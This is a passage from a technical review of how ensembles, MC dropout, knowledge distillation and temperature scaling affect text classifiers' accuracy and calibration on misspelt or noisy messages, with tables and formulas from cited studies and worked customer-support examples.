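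The ensemble had better Brier scores than the single network and distinguished clicks from non-clicks better. Its lead over the other methods generally grew as noise increased, although MC dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble at replacement rates above 60%. The median log loss was 0.55 for the ensemble and 0.79 for the single network, so the ensemble probably made far fewer extremely confident mistakes.

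However, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097 or MC dropout's 0.085. The ensemble did do better over most of the range on the part of the Brier score that measures calibration. Any claim that this study shows ensembles stay calibrated under noise therefore needs to specify the measure.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on noisy text, though only for MC dropout. They used five passes with a fifth of the units off. Averaged over their three tasks, two models and all the noisy test sets, the ECE was 0.1305 with MC dropout and 0.1485 with a single pass. That is an improvement of 12%, but it was very uneven:

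| Task | Reduction in ECE, BERT | Reduction in ECE, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 27% | 23% |
| AG-News | 2% | 6% |
| Emotion | 11% | 5% |

Part of the gain on QNLI may be unrelated to noise, because both models were already overconfident on clean QNLI text. That can't be the whole explanation, since they were about as overconfident on clean AG-News text, where the gain was small. These figures are averages over all five noise intensities and exclude clean text, so they aren't enough to tell whether MC dropout slowed the decline or started from a better level. Zhang and colleagues left out deep ensembles because they thought these needed too much memory to be practical.

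Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, also compared MC dropout with a single pass. Their MC dropout used 50 passes, with dropout only near the end of the network. On clean text, the ECE of the two methods differed by less than 0.01 on all five datasets. When they added random Gaussian noise to BERT's vectors for the newsgroup posts, the single pass became highly overconfident, and MC dropout was noticeably less overconfident.

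They conclude that MC dropout is more resilient to noise, but they tested Gaussian noise in the vectors rather than errors in the text. Gaussian noise randomly changes the numbers in a vector, so the result may not correspond to any real word. A typo in "nature" instead replaces its vector with the well-trained vectors of other word pieces in BERT's vocabulary. A method could therefore recognise Gaussian noise and still miss typos.

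*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a recent test with typos. Its method, also called UAT-LITE, is a variant of MC dropout that measures how much each token's vector varies between passes and weakens the attention scores of tokens that vary a lot. On clean text, it was better calibrated than both a single BERT and ordinary MC dropout. But its small lead over BERT almost disappeared when the researchers swapped characters in film reviews at a rate of 5%. BERT's ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.133, and UAT-LITE's rose from 0.055 to 0.132.

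One possible reason is that UAT-LITE measures the variation before the network combines the tokens. "Nat", "ue" and "e" are all familiar tokens, so nothing at that stage shows that they come from a misspelt word.

Ruan and colleagues included an ensemble in their study of stress in Reddit posts, but the comparison isn't much help because of doubts about how they scored it. None of these studies compares a single BERT with an ensemble of separately fine-tuned ones at a range of typo rates, which is the experiment that would settle whether ensembles cope better with typos.

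### A better start or a slower decline?

A method can look robust on noisy data just because it was better on clean data. With images, this explains most of the ensembles' advantage in accuracy. In *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025), a standard ensemble and a single network were both about 36 points less accurate on the most heavily corrupted photographs than on clean ones. The ensemble fell from 91.6% to 56.1%, and the single network from 89.7% to 53.5%.

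Calibration on images is different. The table compares how much ECE rose in three tests. For the first two, from Ovadia and colleagues, the rise is from the lower to the upper quartile across the shifted test sets. For the film reviews, it is from clean text to text with swapped characters.

| Test | Single network | Averaged predictions | Rise, single | Rise, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs, ten networks | 0.057 to 0.288 | 0.031 to 0.110 | 0.231 | 0.079 |
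| Advertisements with random categories, ten networks | 0.041 to 0.135 | 0.044 to 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews with swapped characters, UAT-LITE | 0.062 to 0.133 | 0.055 to 0.132 | 0.071 | 0.077 |

On photographs, the ensemble's calibration clearly declined more slowly than a single network's. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the width of a single network didn't help, so the ensemble's larger size alone doesn't explain the difference. But in the two tests closer to noisy text, the ensemble's ECE rose about as fast as a single network's.

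Shared pretraining can't fully explain this, because the advertising networks had none. Another explanation is that random categories and misspelt words both give a network familiar tokens in the wrong place. The misspelling "abd", for example, has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary. Networks trained on the same data learn similar meanings for the same tokens, so they are likely to make the same mistakes when those tokens are misplaced. A blurred photograph contains no familiar tokens that would lead them all to the same mistake. This explanation is speculative, and there were only two tests, but it fits the results better than the idea that averaging protects against any kind of noise.

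The evidence on error detection is weaker still. Holm and colleagues ranked clean newsgroup posts by uncertainty and removed the least certain 20%. This raised the F1 score from 0.858 to 0.945 with a single pass, but only from 0.859 to 0.923 with the average of 50 passes. Varshney and colleagues' results with MC dropout were also disappointing. Neither study tested typos, but given their results, it is hard to assume that averaging will find more of a classifier's mistakes.

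### What averaging costs

If one network needs computation $c$ per message and storage $s$, then $k$ members need the following:

| Method | Computation per message | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | $c$ | $s$ |
| MC dropout | $kc$ | $s$ |
| Deep ensemble | $kc$ | $ks$ |

A deep ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training by $k$. Ensembles of adapters save most of the storage, but not the computation, because each member still needs its own pass through the large model. Five members are probably enough, since Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 on images and found that most of the benefit came from the first five.

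Dropout near the end of the network takes less computation, because the earlier layers need to run only once. Even so, the 50 passes in Holm and colleagues' study took between 12 and 272 times as long as a single pass, depending on the dataset. The absolute times could still be short, with fifty passes over the newsgroup test set taking about 1.1 seconds in total. The timings also evidently exclude BERT itself, which would account for most of the computation in a real system, so the relative slowdown there would be smaller.

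For many companies, it is more useful to compare an ensemble with a better single model. Ten copies of Laya would have about as many parameters as one Tev1-4B. In Delaunay's tests with typos in 20% of content words, Laya got 72.7% right and Tev1-4B got 91.3%. An ensemble of Laya models would have to add almost 19 points to match Tev1-4B, while the image ensemble added two or three. The large improvement in log loss on the advertising data is a good reason to try an ensemble for a company that already uses the best model it can get, or one for which a few confident mistakes are very expensive.

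A company can check whether an ensemble is likely to help before paying for five networks. It can fine-tune its classifier twice with different random seeds, run both copies on a few hundred labelled messages from real customers, typos included, and count how often both choose the same wrong class with confidence above the threshold. Averaging the two copies' predictions would leave all of these errors above the threshold. If they make up most of the confident errors, three more copies trained in the same way are unlikely to catch many of them.

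## Distilled models compared with their teachers

A company that can't afford to run five networks on every message could train one network to imitate them. In distillation, a trained model or ensemble (the teacher) assigns probabilities to a set of texts, and a new model (the student) learns to reproduce those probabilities. They carry more information than ordinary labels. A message's label may be just "refund", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "account access" was more plausible than the other wrong answers.

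### Three kinds of distillation

Researchers use the word for compressing a large model, for copying an ensemble's average prediction and for copying the spread of its predictions. In compression, the student is smaller than the teacher and usually trains on the right answers as well as the teacher's probabilities. If $p^S_y$ is the probability that the student gives to the right class, its loss on one text is

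$$L_{\text{compression}} = -\ln p^S_y + \lambda \sum_j q^T_j \ln\frac{q^T_j}{q^S_j}$$

Here $q^T$ and $q^S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, computed after dividing their raw scores by a temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the differences between unlikely classes easier to learn from. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. The weight on this imitation term is $\lambda$.

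To copy an ensemble's average, the student minimises the same divergence from the averaged probabilities $\bar{p}$:

$$L_{\text{average}} = \sum_j \bar{p}_j \ln\frac{\bar{p}_j}{p^S_j}$$

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, proposed copying the spread as well. Their student outputs a positive number $\alpha_j$ for each class instead of a probability. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. The student's prediction for class $j$ is $\alpha_j/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_j$. A high $\alpha_0$ means that the ensemble's members agree. The loss is lowest when the distribution makes the predictions of all $M$ members as likely as possible:

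$$L_{\text{spread}} = -\left[\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_j \ln\Gamma(\alpha_j) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}(\alpha_j-1)\ln p_{mj}\right]$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

### Why averaging discards disagreement

It might seem that a student could learn about disagreement by training on each member's predictions separately. But Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, show that this gives exactly the same loss as training on the average:

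$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_j p_{mj}\ln p^S_j = -\sum_j \bar{p}_j \ln p^S_j$$

This loss depends on the members' probabilities only through their average. The Dirichlet loss uses the average of their logarithms, which also depends on how far apart the probabilities are. The table shows the best possible fit for two invented ensembles. The first is the one that disagreed about a refund request.

| Probability of refund from each member | Average | Best $\alpha$ for refund and account access | $\alpha_0$ |
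|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.44 and 1.10 | 2.5 |
| 0.55, 0.57, 0.59 | 0.57 | about 520 and 400 | about 920 |

A student trained only on the ensemble's average prediction has the same target in both rows, while one trained on the spread of the members' predictions can distinguish the rows, though not perfectly. In the first row, the ensemble's mutual information, which measures how much its members disagree, is 0.18, and the fitted Dirichlet distribution gives 0.16.

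Despite this loss of information, the student trained on the average still has low confidence in the refund request, so the message still goes to an employee. The student can't show whether the networks disagreed or all had low confidence, but it keeps the entropy of the average, which was the better warning in Van Landeghem and colleagues' tests.

There are other ways to keep the spread. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, a 2025 paper, describes training one student for each member, which preserves the disagreement but brings back much of the cost unless the students share most of their layers. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, have the student predict a mean $\mu_j$ and a log variance $s_j$ for each raw score. For a raw score $z_j$ sampled from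 a teacher with MC dropout, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left[e^{-s_j}(z_j-\mu_j)^2 + s_j\right]$$

Samples far from the student's mean add heavily to the loss when the student predicts too little variance, and the last term raises the loss when it predicts too much. Shen and colleagues found this approach much more stable to train than a Dirichlet distribution. They also added the ordinary loss on the correct labels, because training on the teacher's samples alone sometimes produced a less accurate student.

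### DistilBERT with typos

DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, with 66 million parameters instead of 110 million. Its developers distilled it during general pretraining, before fine-tuning for any particular task. *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification* (Sadi, Khan and Saber, 2024) compared the two models on patient reports, from which they had to list which of 49 diseases could explain a patient's symptoms.

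The researchers added random keyboard typos to half of the sentences about symptoms and medical history, with one in each short sentence and several in longer ones. The scores are F1.

| Model | Clean text | With typos | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.44 | 93.70 | 3.74 |
| DistilBERT | 97.04 | 92.62 | 4.42 |
| RoBERTa | 97.28 | 94.49 | 2.79 |

Typos lowered the score of DistilBERT, the compressed version of BERT, slightly more than BERT's. The same happened when both models were trained on more varied wording, with drops of 4.09 for DistilBERT and 3.47 for BERT, so the difference probably isn't just luck in training. But it is small, as typos multiplied the share of wrong disease labels by 2.4 for DistilBERT and 2.3 for BERT. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa, which are similar in size, was larger than the gap between BERT and DistilBERT.

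Typos reduced DistilBERT's confidence more than its F1 score suggests. On clean text, it gave the patient's actual disease a probability of at least 0.95 in 98.3% of reports, the highest share of any model. With typos, this fell to 93.8%, while RoBERTa's share fell only from 97.1% to 95.5%. A clinic that acted only on diagnoses above 0.95 would therefore have switched its preference from DistilBERT to RoBERTa after testing them on text with typos.

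The reports came from 223 sentence templates, so they are far more uniform than what patients would write, and typos might do more damage in free text. The study also includes no small model trained without distillation, so it can't show whether DistilBERT's extra loss comes from distillation or from having fewer parameters.

### Compressed models on misleading sentence pairs

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) compared distilled models with their teachers in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. Their difficult test sets contain correctly spelt sentences on which shortcuts fail, such as assuming that two sentences agree because they share most of their words. They didn't use random noise.

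They tested two distilled models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and two undistilled models of the same size. The undistilled models were BERT's first six layers and a six-layer model pretrained separately. They also tested pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. The table pairs each ordinary test with a difficult version. In FEVER, the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and in QQP, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

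| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 86.2% | 58.9% | 90.9% | 48.9% |
| BERT with 40% of weights pruned | 84.0% | 54.7% | 86.4% | 57.2% | 90.5% | 46.6% |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 84.5% | 51.9% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| MiniLM | 83.1% | 51.4% | 84.2% | 53.4% | 89.9% | 46.8% |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8% | 51.6% | 84.4% | 52.6% | 90.0% | 46.0% |
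| Six-layer model, own pretraining | 81.6% | 52.2% | 85.8% | 54.7% | 90.0% | 46.4% |

Compression harmed the models more than ordinary tests showed. DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on MNLI but 8.6 on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The damage from pruning was even less visible on MNLI. With only 20% of its weights removed, BERT gained 0.2 points there but lost 4.3 on HANS. The pruned models did well on easy examples and increasingly badly on hard ones.

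Du and colleagues conclude that distillation itself contributes significantly to the lower robustness, but their evidence is thin, because having fewer parameters explains the results about as well. They divide each compressed model's relative loss on the difficult sets by BERT's, so a result above 1 means the model is less robust than BERT. The averages are 1.16 for both distilled models, 1.16 for the truncated BERT and 1.13 for the separately pretrained model. All four small models perform close to chance on HANS, and DistilBERT is the best of them on PAWS.

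Unlike DistilBERT and MiniLM, the students in *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) were trained on their teacher's outputs for these particular tasks. The teacher was a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with 355 million parameters, and the students started from DistilRoBERTa, which has 82 million. The researchers tested all the models on misleading sentence pairs, again without random noise.

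The baseline is DistilRoBERTa fine-tuned on the labels alone. Annealing-KD trains it on the teacher's raw scores, which are scaled down at first and gradually returned to full size. MATE-KD adds new texts made by a second network, which hides 30% of the words in a training text and fills the gaps so that the teacher's and student's outputs differ as much as possible. The student is then trained to match the teacher's output on these texts. ComKD combines Annealing-KD and MATE-KD.

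| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (teacher) | 90.2% | 78.2% | 43.3% |
| DistilRoBERTa, labels only | 83.8% | 58.6% | 34.8% |
| Annealing-KD | 84.5% | 61.2% | 35.8% |
| MATE-KD | 86.3% | 63.6% | 38.3% |
| ComKD | 87.2% | 68.6% | 35.2% |

Every student did better than DistilRoBERTa trained on labels alone, so copying a teacher's answers on the task can pass on some robustness. But most of the teacher's advantage didn't carry over. On HANS, Annealing-KD closed 13% of the gap between DistilRoBERTa and the teacher. Adding the new texts, as ComKD does, raised this to 51%. But on PAWS, adding them to Annealing-KD didn't help.

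Li and colleagues also attacked the models by replacing the words that mattered most, up to 15% of each text, with synonyms. With BERT as the teacher, the average score was 80.2 for BERT, 75.9 for DistilBERT trained on labels alone and 79.9 for ComKD. The attack was weak, so these scores are limited evidence that ComKD inherited BERT's robustness. BERT scored higher on the attacked MNLI pairs (89.8%) than on the ordinary ones (84.6%), perhaps because the researchers kept only altered pairs that stayed close to the originals. With RoBERTa-large as the teacher, every model scored about 37% on the attacked MNLI pairs, barely better than guessing among three classes, so something may have been wrong with that test set.

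### How much calibration the student keeps

A student that is less accurate than its teacher can still be useful if its confidence is reliable. Guo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa networks, corrected each with temperature scaling, averaged them and distilled the average into a single network of the same size. They measured calibration on the original tasks and on other datasets for the same kind of task. For example, a model trained for language inference on one collection of sentence pairs had to classify pairs from another. The other datasets test a change of source and subject, not random noise. The table gives the expected calibration error in points.

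| Model | Original tasks | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.8 | 19.3 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 4.4 | 16.4 |
| Ensemble of two | 6.1 | 16.6 |
| Ensemble of two, temperature scaling | 4.5 | 15.4 |
| Student of the plain ensemble | 6.1 | 19.9 |
| Student of the corrected ensemble | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| The same, with an adjusted teacher temperature | 4.9 | 15.5 |

The plain ensemble was 2.7 points better calibrated than a single network on the other datasets, but its student was no better than a network trained in the ordinary way. Temperature scaling passed to the student much more easily. To compare the two, the researchers divided the improvement among students by the improvement among teachers:

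$$\text{share passed on} = \frac{\text{error of student without the change} - \text{error of student with it}}{\text{error of teacher without the change} - \text{error of teacher with it}}$$

The median across several calibration measures was 41% for the ensemble and 111% for temperature scaling. This is probably because temperature scaling changes the teacher's confidence on every text, so the student can learn the correction from the original data. The ensemble's benefit on the other datasets depends on how its members disagree there, and the student is never trained on those disagreements.

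The student in the last row of the table was trained with a slightly different loss. Ordinary distillation often divides both models' raw scores by the same temperature, so the student's divided scores match the teacher's, but its actual confidence may not. Guo and colleagues instead divided only the teacher's scores, using the temperature that gave the teacher the best probabilities. This student was almost as well calibrated as its teacher on the other datasets and took half the computation to run. But it was only 0.9 points better than a single network with temperature scaling, which takes much less computation to train.

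*Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (2026) supports calibrating a teacher model before distilling it. Students trained to match a calibrated teacher were better calibrated and did better on ambiguous and rare cases than students trained to match an overconfident one. These results don't establish that the benefit extends to typos, although misspelt messages resemble ambiguous ones in some ways.

### How well students copy the spread

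Malinin and colleagues ran their main experiments on images. They trained 100 networks on each of three collections and distilled each set of 100 into a single network, once with the spread of the set's predictions and once without it. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The last row is the AUROC for telling familiar images from photographs of unfamiliar scenes, which is a different task from detecting errors.

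| Measure | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Student of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| Expected calibration error, in points | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| AUROC for unfamiliar images | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.738 | 0.806 |

Both students kept about 60% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy, but the one trained on the ensemble's average prediction kept only 14% of the gain in calibration, while the one trained on the spread of its members' predictions kept 54%. Although the first student was more accurate than an ordinary single network here, it was worse at recognising unfamiliar images, as it was in three of the other five comparisons.

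The differences were much smaller for finding errors among familiar images. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* reports scores on this task of 72.5 for the single network, 75.0 for the ensemble, 73.1 for the student that copied the average and 73.7 for the student that copied the spread. Copying the spread should therefore bring a modest benefit to anyone who mainly wants to send doubtful messages to a person.

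A Dirichlet distribution also can't reproduce every kind of disagreement. If some networks give refund a probability of about 0.8 and the rest about 0.3, the fitted distribution has to cover the space between the two groups as well. Malinin and colleagues found that their student was more uncertain about unfamiliar images than the ensemble was. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) avoids the Dirichlet's limit by having the student predict a mixture of several clusters. Its student estimates in a single pass how much a language model's written answers would vary in meaning. It isn't a classifier, but a mixture could in principle also describe a divided ensemble.

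Nemani and colleagues applied distribution distillation to text classification with the generative model Mistral 7B. One of their teachers averaged the model's answers to several differently worded prompts. The other sampled different versions of a small set of extra weights. The researchers compared a student trained on the teacher's average prediction with one that outputs a Dirichlet distribution. They tested both on product reviews, film reviews, questions sorted by topic and YouTube comments.

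According to Nemani and colleagues, the students matched their teachers reasonably well in accuracy and uncertainty and were much faster. On the topic questions, the Dirichlet student took 268 seconds and the teacher with several prompts took 9,852. The student trained only on the teacher's average prediction was about as fast as the Dirichlet student, so learning the spread of predictions as well adds almost no time after training. The tests included unfamiliar data but not typos. The teacher's predictions may also vary little between prompts when a word is misspelt, which would leave the student little variation to learn.

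Distillation can hide how much a student would change if it were trained again. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) examines linear regression, small neural networks and language models. Standard distillation made each student's predictions less varied than they should have been, but students from separate training runs still differed substantially. A shop could therefore distil the same ensemble twice and get two students that give the same message different labels, both with high confidence.

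### Does a student inherit robustness to noise?

The argument that it does seems simple. If an ensemble handles typos better than a single network, and the student reproduces the ensemble, the student should handle typos better too. But the student reproduces the ensemble only on the texts used for distillation. Over $N$ such texts, its loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{KL}\bigl(p^T(x_i)\,\|\,p^S(x_i)\bigr)$$

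If every $x_i$ is clean, no term in the sum involves a misspelt message. Two students with the same loss could copy the teacher perfectly on "please refund me" but give different answers to "please refnd me".

DistilBERT splits "natuee" into the same pieces as BERT and has learned similar meanings for them, so in practice its behaviour on noisy text isn't arbitrary. Nemani and colleagues start a student from its teacher's weights when the two share an underlying model, so the student probably begins with much of its teacher's behaviour on typos. But further training on clean texts doesn't penalise the student for losing that behaviour.

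Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 networks to classify artificial data points on three spiral arms, then distilled it into a student using only the training points. The student's error rate was 12.47%, almost the same as the ensemble's 12.37%. In some areas far from the spirals, however, the student's knowledge uncertainty was low even though it had seen no points there. When the researchers added a ring of distant points labelled with the ensemble's predictions, the student's uncertainty there became much closer to the ensemble's.

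Distilling on the teacher's own training data can also make the student too certain. The teacher has already learned those examples, so the predictions of its ensemble members or dropout passes differ less on them than on new ones. Shen and colleagues warn of this problem, and they improved the student's uncertainty estimates by randomly changing the brightness, contrast and colours of the images during distillation. Training the teacher on the same altered images didn't bring the same improvement. The benefit therefore seems to come from training the student on the teacher's predictions for images the teacher hasn't memorised, and not just from more varied data.

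The closest test on text is Sonnenburg's master's thesis on hate speech detection, *Enhancing Transformer Architectures with Real-Time Uncertainty for Reliable Text Classification*. Sonnenburg distils a BERT teacher that uses MC dropout into a student that needs only one pass. The method appears to be Shen and colleagues', since it has the same name and the same sample counts, with five teacher passes and ten random variations of each. Sonnenburg then compares the teacher and student on perturbed copies of the test set.

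According to the thesis's summary, the student kept the teacher's accuracy, had better calibration and uncertainty estimates, and was significantly more robust as a result. A student can be better calibrated than its teacher because the method of Shen and colleagues also trains it on the correct labels. But the summary doesn't name the types of noise or give figures. The student may have been better calibrated on clean text and then declined just as fast as the teacher as noise increased, which would not be robustness to noise. The evidence also comes from one thesis on one task. Hate speech often contains deliberately disguised words, so the result may not apply to ordinary typing errors.

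Sonnenburg also trained another student on an augmented set of distillation texts. Comparing it with the ordinary student would test the argument directly, because the two share a teacher and a task and differ mainly in their texts. If training on clean texts doesn't determine how a student behaves on noisy ones, the augmented student should stay closer to its teacher on the perturbed test set, while the two students do about equally well on clean text. The summary doesn't report this comparison, so the thesis's headline result can't show whether students inherit robustness from clean texts alone. The image experiments and ComKD's result on HANS suggest that they inherit only part of it.

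Training the student on noisy texts also has a limit, because the student copies the teacher's mistakes on them. If the teacher confidently assigns "please refnd me" to account access, the student learns to do the same. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MC dropout only slightly improved calibration on noisy text, so a student that perfectly copied a teacher using MC dropout would still be badly calibrated on such text.

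When the noise is artificial, the clean version $x$ of each noisy text $\tilde{x}$ is available, which allows a choice between two losses:

$$\text{KL}\bigl(p^T(\tilde{x})\,\|\,p^S(\tilde{x})\bigr) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{KL}\bigl(p^T(x)\,\|\,p^S(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The left-hand loss teaches the student to be as uncertain about the typo as the teacher is. The right-hand loss teaches it to answer as if the typo weren't there, which could make it more accurate than its teacher on misspelt text, much as ordinary training on noisy examples might. It could also make the student too confident when the noise has destroyed the meaning, and teach it an answer that no longer fits the text when a typo has turned "not" into "now".

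A company can also distil on real customer messages. These already contain the typos, missing punctuation and odd abbreviations that the student will have to process in use, and nobody has to label them because the teacher supplies the probabilities. The company still needs a few hundred labelled messages to test the student, ideally many of them with typos. If the student is much less accurate or much more overconfident than the teacher on these test messages, but not on clean text, the distillation set probably contained too few messages like them.

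## Recalibration, noisy training and text correction

A company that has chosen a classifier can still adjust its probabilities, train it on noisy text, or correct each message before classifying it. The table lists what each method can improve or worsen.

| Repair | Accuracy | Calibration | Uncertainty quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all messages | No | Yes | Hardly |
| A separate correction for each message | No | Yes | Yes |
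| Training on noisy text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting the text first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l/T}}$$

The highest score stays the highest, so the predicted class never changes. A temperature of 2 has this effect on the shop's three messages:

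| Message | Prediction | Confidence, $T=1$ | Confidence, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typos | Right | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| One typo | Right | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Two typos | Wrong | 0.77 | 0.56 |

With a threshold of 0.75, all three messages now go to an employee. This prevents the mistake, but the wrong prediction still has higher confidence than the correct prediction for the message with one typo.

Temperature scaling can't change how predictions rank when there are two classes, and it usually changes the ranking only slightly when there are more. Brom and Weigang counted how many requests per 1,000 a model could answer by itself under a 99% accuracy target. Temperature scaling raised the number from 882 to 883 for the fine-tuned Laya and from 180 to 277 for the typed-decisions version.

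Developers choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a labelled sample. Brom and Weigang prove that only one value does this if the classifier makes some mistakes on the sample. If the classifier gets every message right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1.

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, can greatly reduce expected calibration error (ECE) on clean text. The typed-decisions Laya's ECE on English requests fell from 0.232 to 0.022. The multilingual version's ECE on Portuguese requests fell from 0.110 to 0.045, though it was still 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Temperature scaling doesn't help much with Jev, because about three quarters of its answers have a probability rounded to exactly 1.00, which no temperature can change.

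### Why a temperature from clean text can fail

Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.03 for BERT on the clean Emotion tweets. Dividing the logits by 1.03 barely changes the predicted probabilities, so the ECE fell only from 0.220 to 0.215 at 20% noise and from 0.301 to 0.292 at 50%.

On the other two tasks, where BERT was already overconfident on clean text, the same method worked better and removed about 40% of the calibration error on noisy text. A temperature fitted on clean text therefore corrects the overconfidence the model had before the noise, but corrects little of the overconfidence that noise adds.

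A single temperature also can't suit clean and noisy messages at once. In the invented example of 100 messages, when the classifier's confidence was 0.95, it was right on 95% of the clean messages but only 80% of the noisy ones. With two classes, a temperature of about 2.1 would lower 0.95 to 0.80, which is correct for those noisy messages but far too low for the clean ones. When its confidence was 0.65, the classifier was right on half of the noisy messages, and no finite temperature can lower a two-class confidence to 0.50.

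Light noise is less of a problem for temperature scaling. In the French tests by Yu and colleagues, a temperature fitted on the original text lowered the ECE, the Brier score and the log loss at both strengths of noise. The noise reduced accuracy by less than two points, so the best temperature probably changed little.

Khan and Misri tested a harder case with a more flexible correction, a histogram map, which adjusts each range of confidence separately. Putting text in capitals lowered the released Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50%. A map fitted on clean text reduced the ECE on the capitalised text from 0.260 to 0.169, and a map fitted on capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. The clean map gave 63% of the improvement that the capitalised map gave. For Maya-v1, the version with further training, it gave only 38%.

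### Adjusting the temperature to the noise

Zhang and colleagues' own solution is to raise the clean temperature in proportion to a measured shift $d$:

$$T_{\text{noisy}} = (1+d)\,T_{\text{clean}}$$

They measure the shift in two ways. One is the average relative rise in entropy over $N$ texts, where $x_i$ is a clean text and $\tilde{x}_i$ its noisy version:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{H(\tilde{x}_i)-H(x_i)}{H(x_i)}$$

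The other is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between the model's outputs on clean and noisy text. The table gives the ECE averaged over all noisy test sets. The best existing method tested was ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for every class.

| Task and model | Clean temperature | Ensemble temperature scaling | Entropy shift | Discrepancy shift |
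|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, BERT | 0.079 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| AG-News, BERT | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| AG-News, RoBERTa | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Emotion, BERT | 0.212 | 0.164 | 0.076 | 0.155 |
| Emotion, RoBERTa | 0.224 | 0.177 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

The entropy version had an average ECE of 0.0464, 52% lower than the 0.0959 for ensemble temperature scaling. The 46% in the paper's abstract is the mean of the six separate percentage reductions.

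This is a large improvement, and it needs no labels for the noisy text. But it does need a clean copy of every noisy message, which a shop doesn't have unless it added the noise itself, as a researcher does. The shop could instead compare the average entropy of incoming messages with that of an old clean sample, but this can give a very different result. Suppose the entropy of one message rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and that of another from 0.50 to 0.60. The relative rises are 400% and 20%, so the formula gives a shift of 2.1, which would triple the temperature. The average entropy rises by only 27%, which gives a shift of 0.27 and would barely raise the temperature. Average entropy can also rise because customers have started asking about something new.

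The method also assumes that entropy rises when accuracy falls. This held for all four kinds of noise that Zhang and colleagues tried, but not equally well. The temperature rose least for near-synonyms, even though they produced a worse ECE than two of the other three kinds.

The assumption can fail completely in a constructed example. In the earlier two-class case of random shifts in the log-odds, accuracy fell from 88% to 50%, but average entropy also fell, by about 15%. The formula would therefore lower the temperature, making the classifier more confident when its answers were no better than guesses. Real noise rarely has this effect, but the right temperature is still not guaranteed to rise in proportion to entropy, and a team without labels couldn't check whether it had.

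The gains are also smallest at light noise levels, where most companies need them. For BERT on Emotion, the entropy version did about as well as ensemble temperature scaling at the lightest noise level and clearly better only at heavier levels.

### A separate correction for each message

Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, avoid the need for clean copies. They measure the distance $d$ between the network's vector for a new message and the nearest vectors from its training texts, then mix the prediction with an even split between the $K$ classes:

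$$p'_j = e^{-\phi d}\,p_j + \left(1-e^{-\phi d}\right)\frac{1}{K}$$

The further a message is from the training data, the closer its probabilities move to $1/K$. The predicted class stays the same, but the ranking of messages can change because each message is at its own distance from the training data. $\phi$ is chosen using clean held-out texts and some texts on other subjects, so no noisy examples are needed.

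In one example, a film review became "sKmple in fo#m but r8ch with h7man events". The model switched to the wrong answer with a confidence of 1.00. The correction lowered this to 0.58, so the model's prediction had a weight of only 16% in the mixture. The corrected confidence on the clean review was still 0.99.

On film reviews and newsgroup posts with random or keyboard errors, the distance method was better calibrated than temperature scaling, with the largest gains again under heavy noise. On clean text from a different source, temperature scaling sometimes did better. With RoBERTa on language inference, temperature scaling had an ECE of 4.5 points, compared with 6.6 for the distance method.

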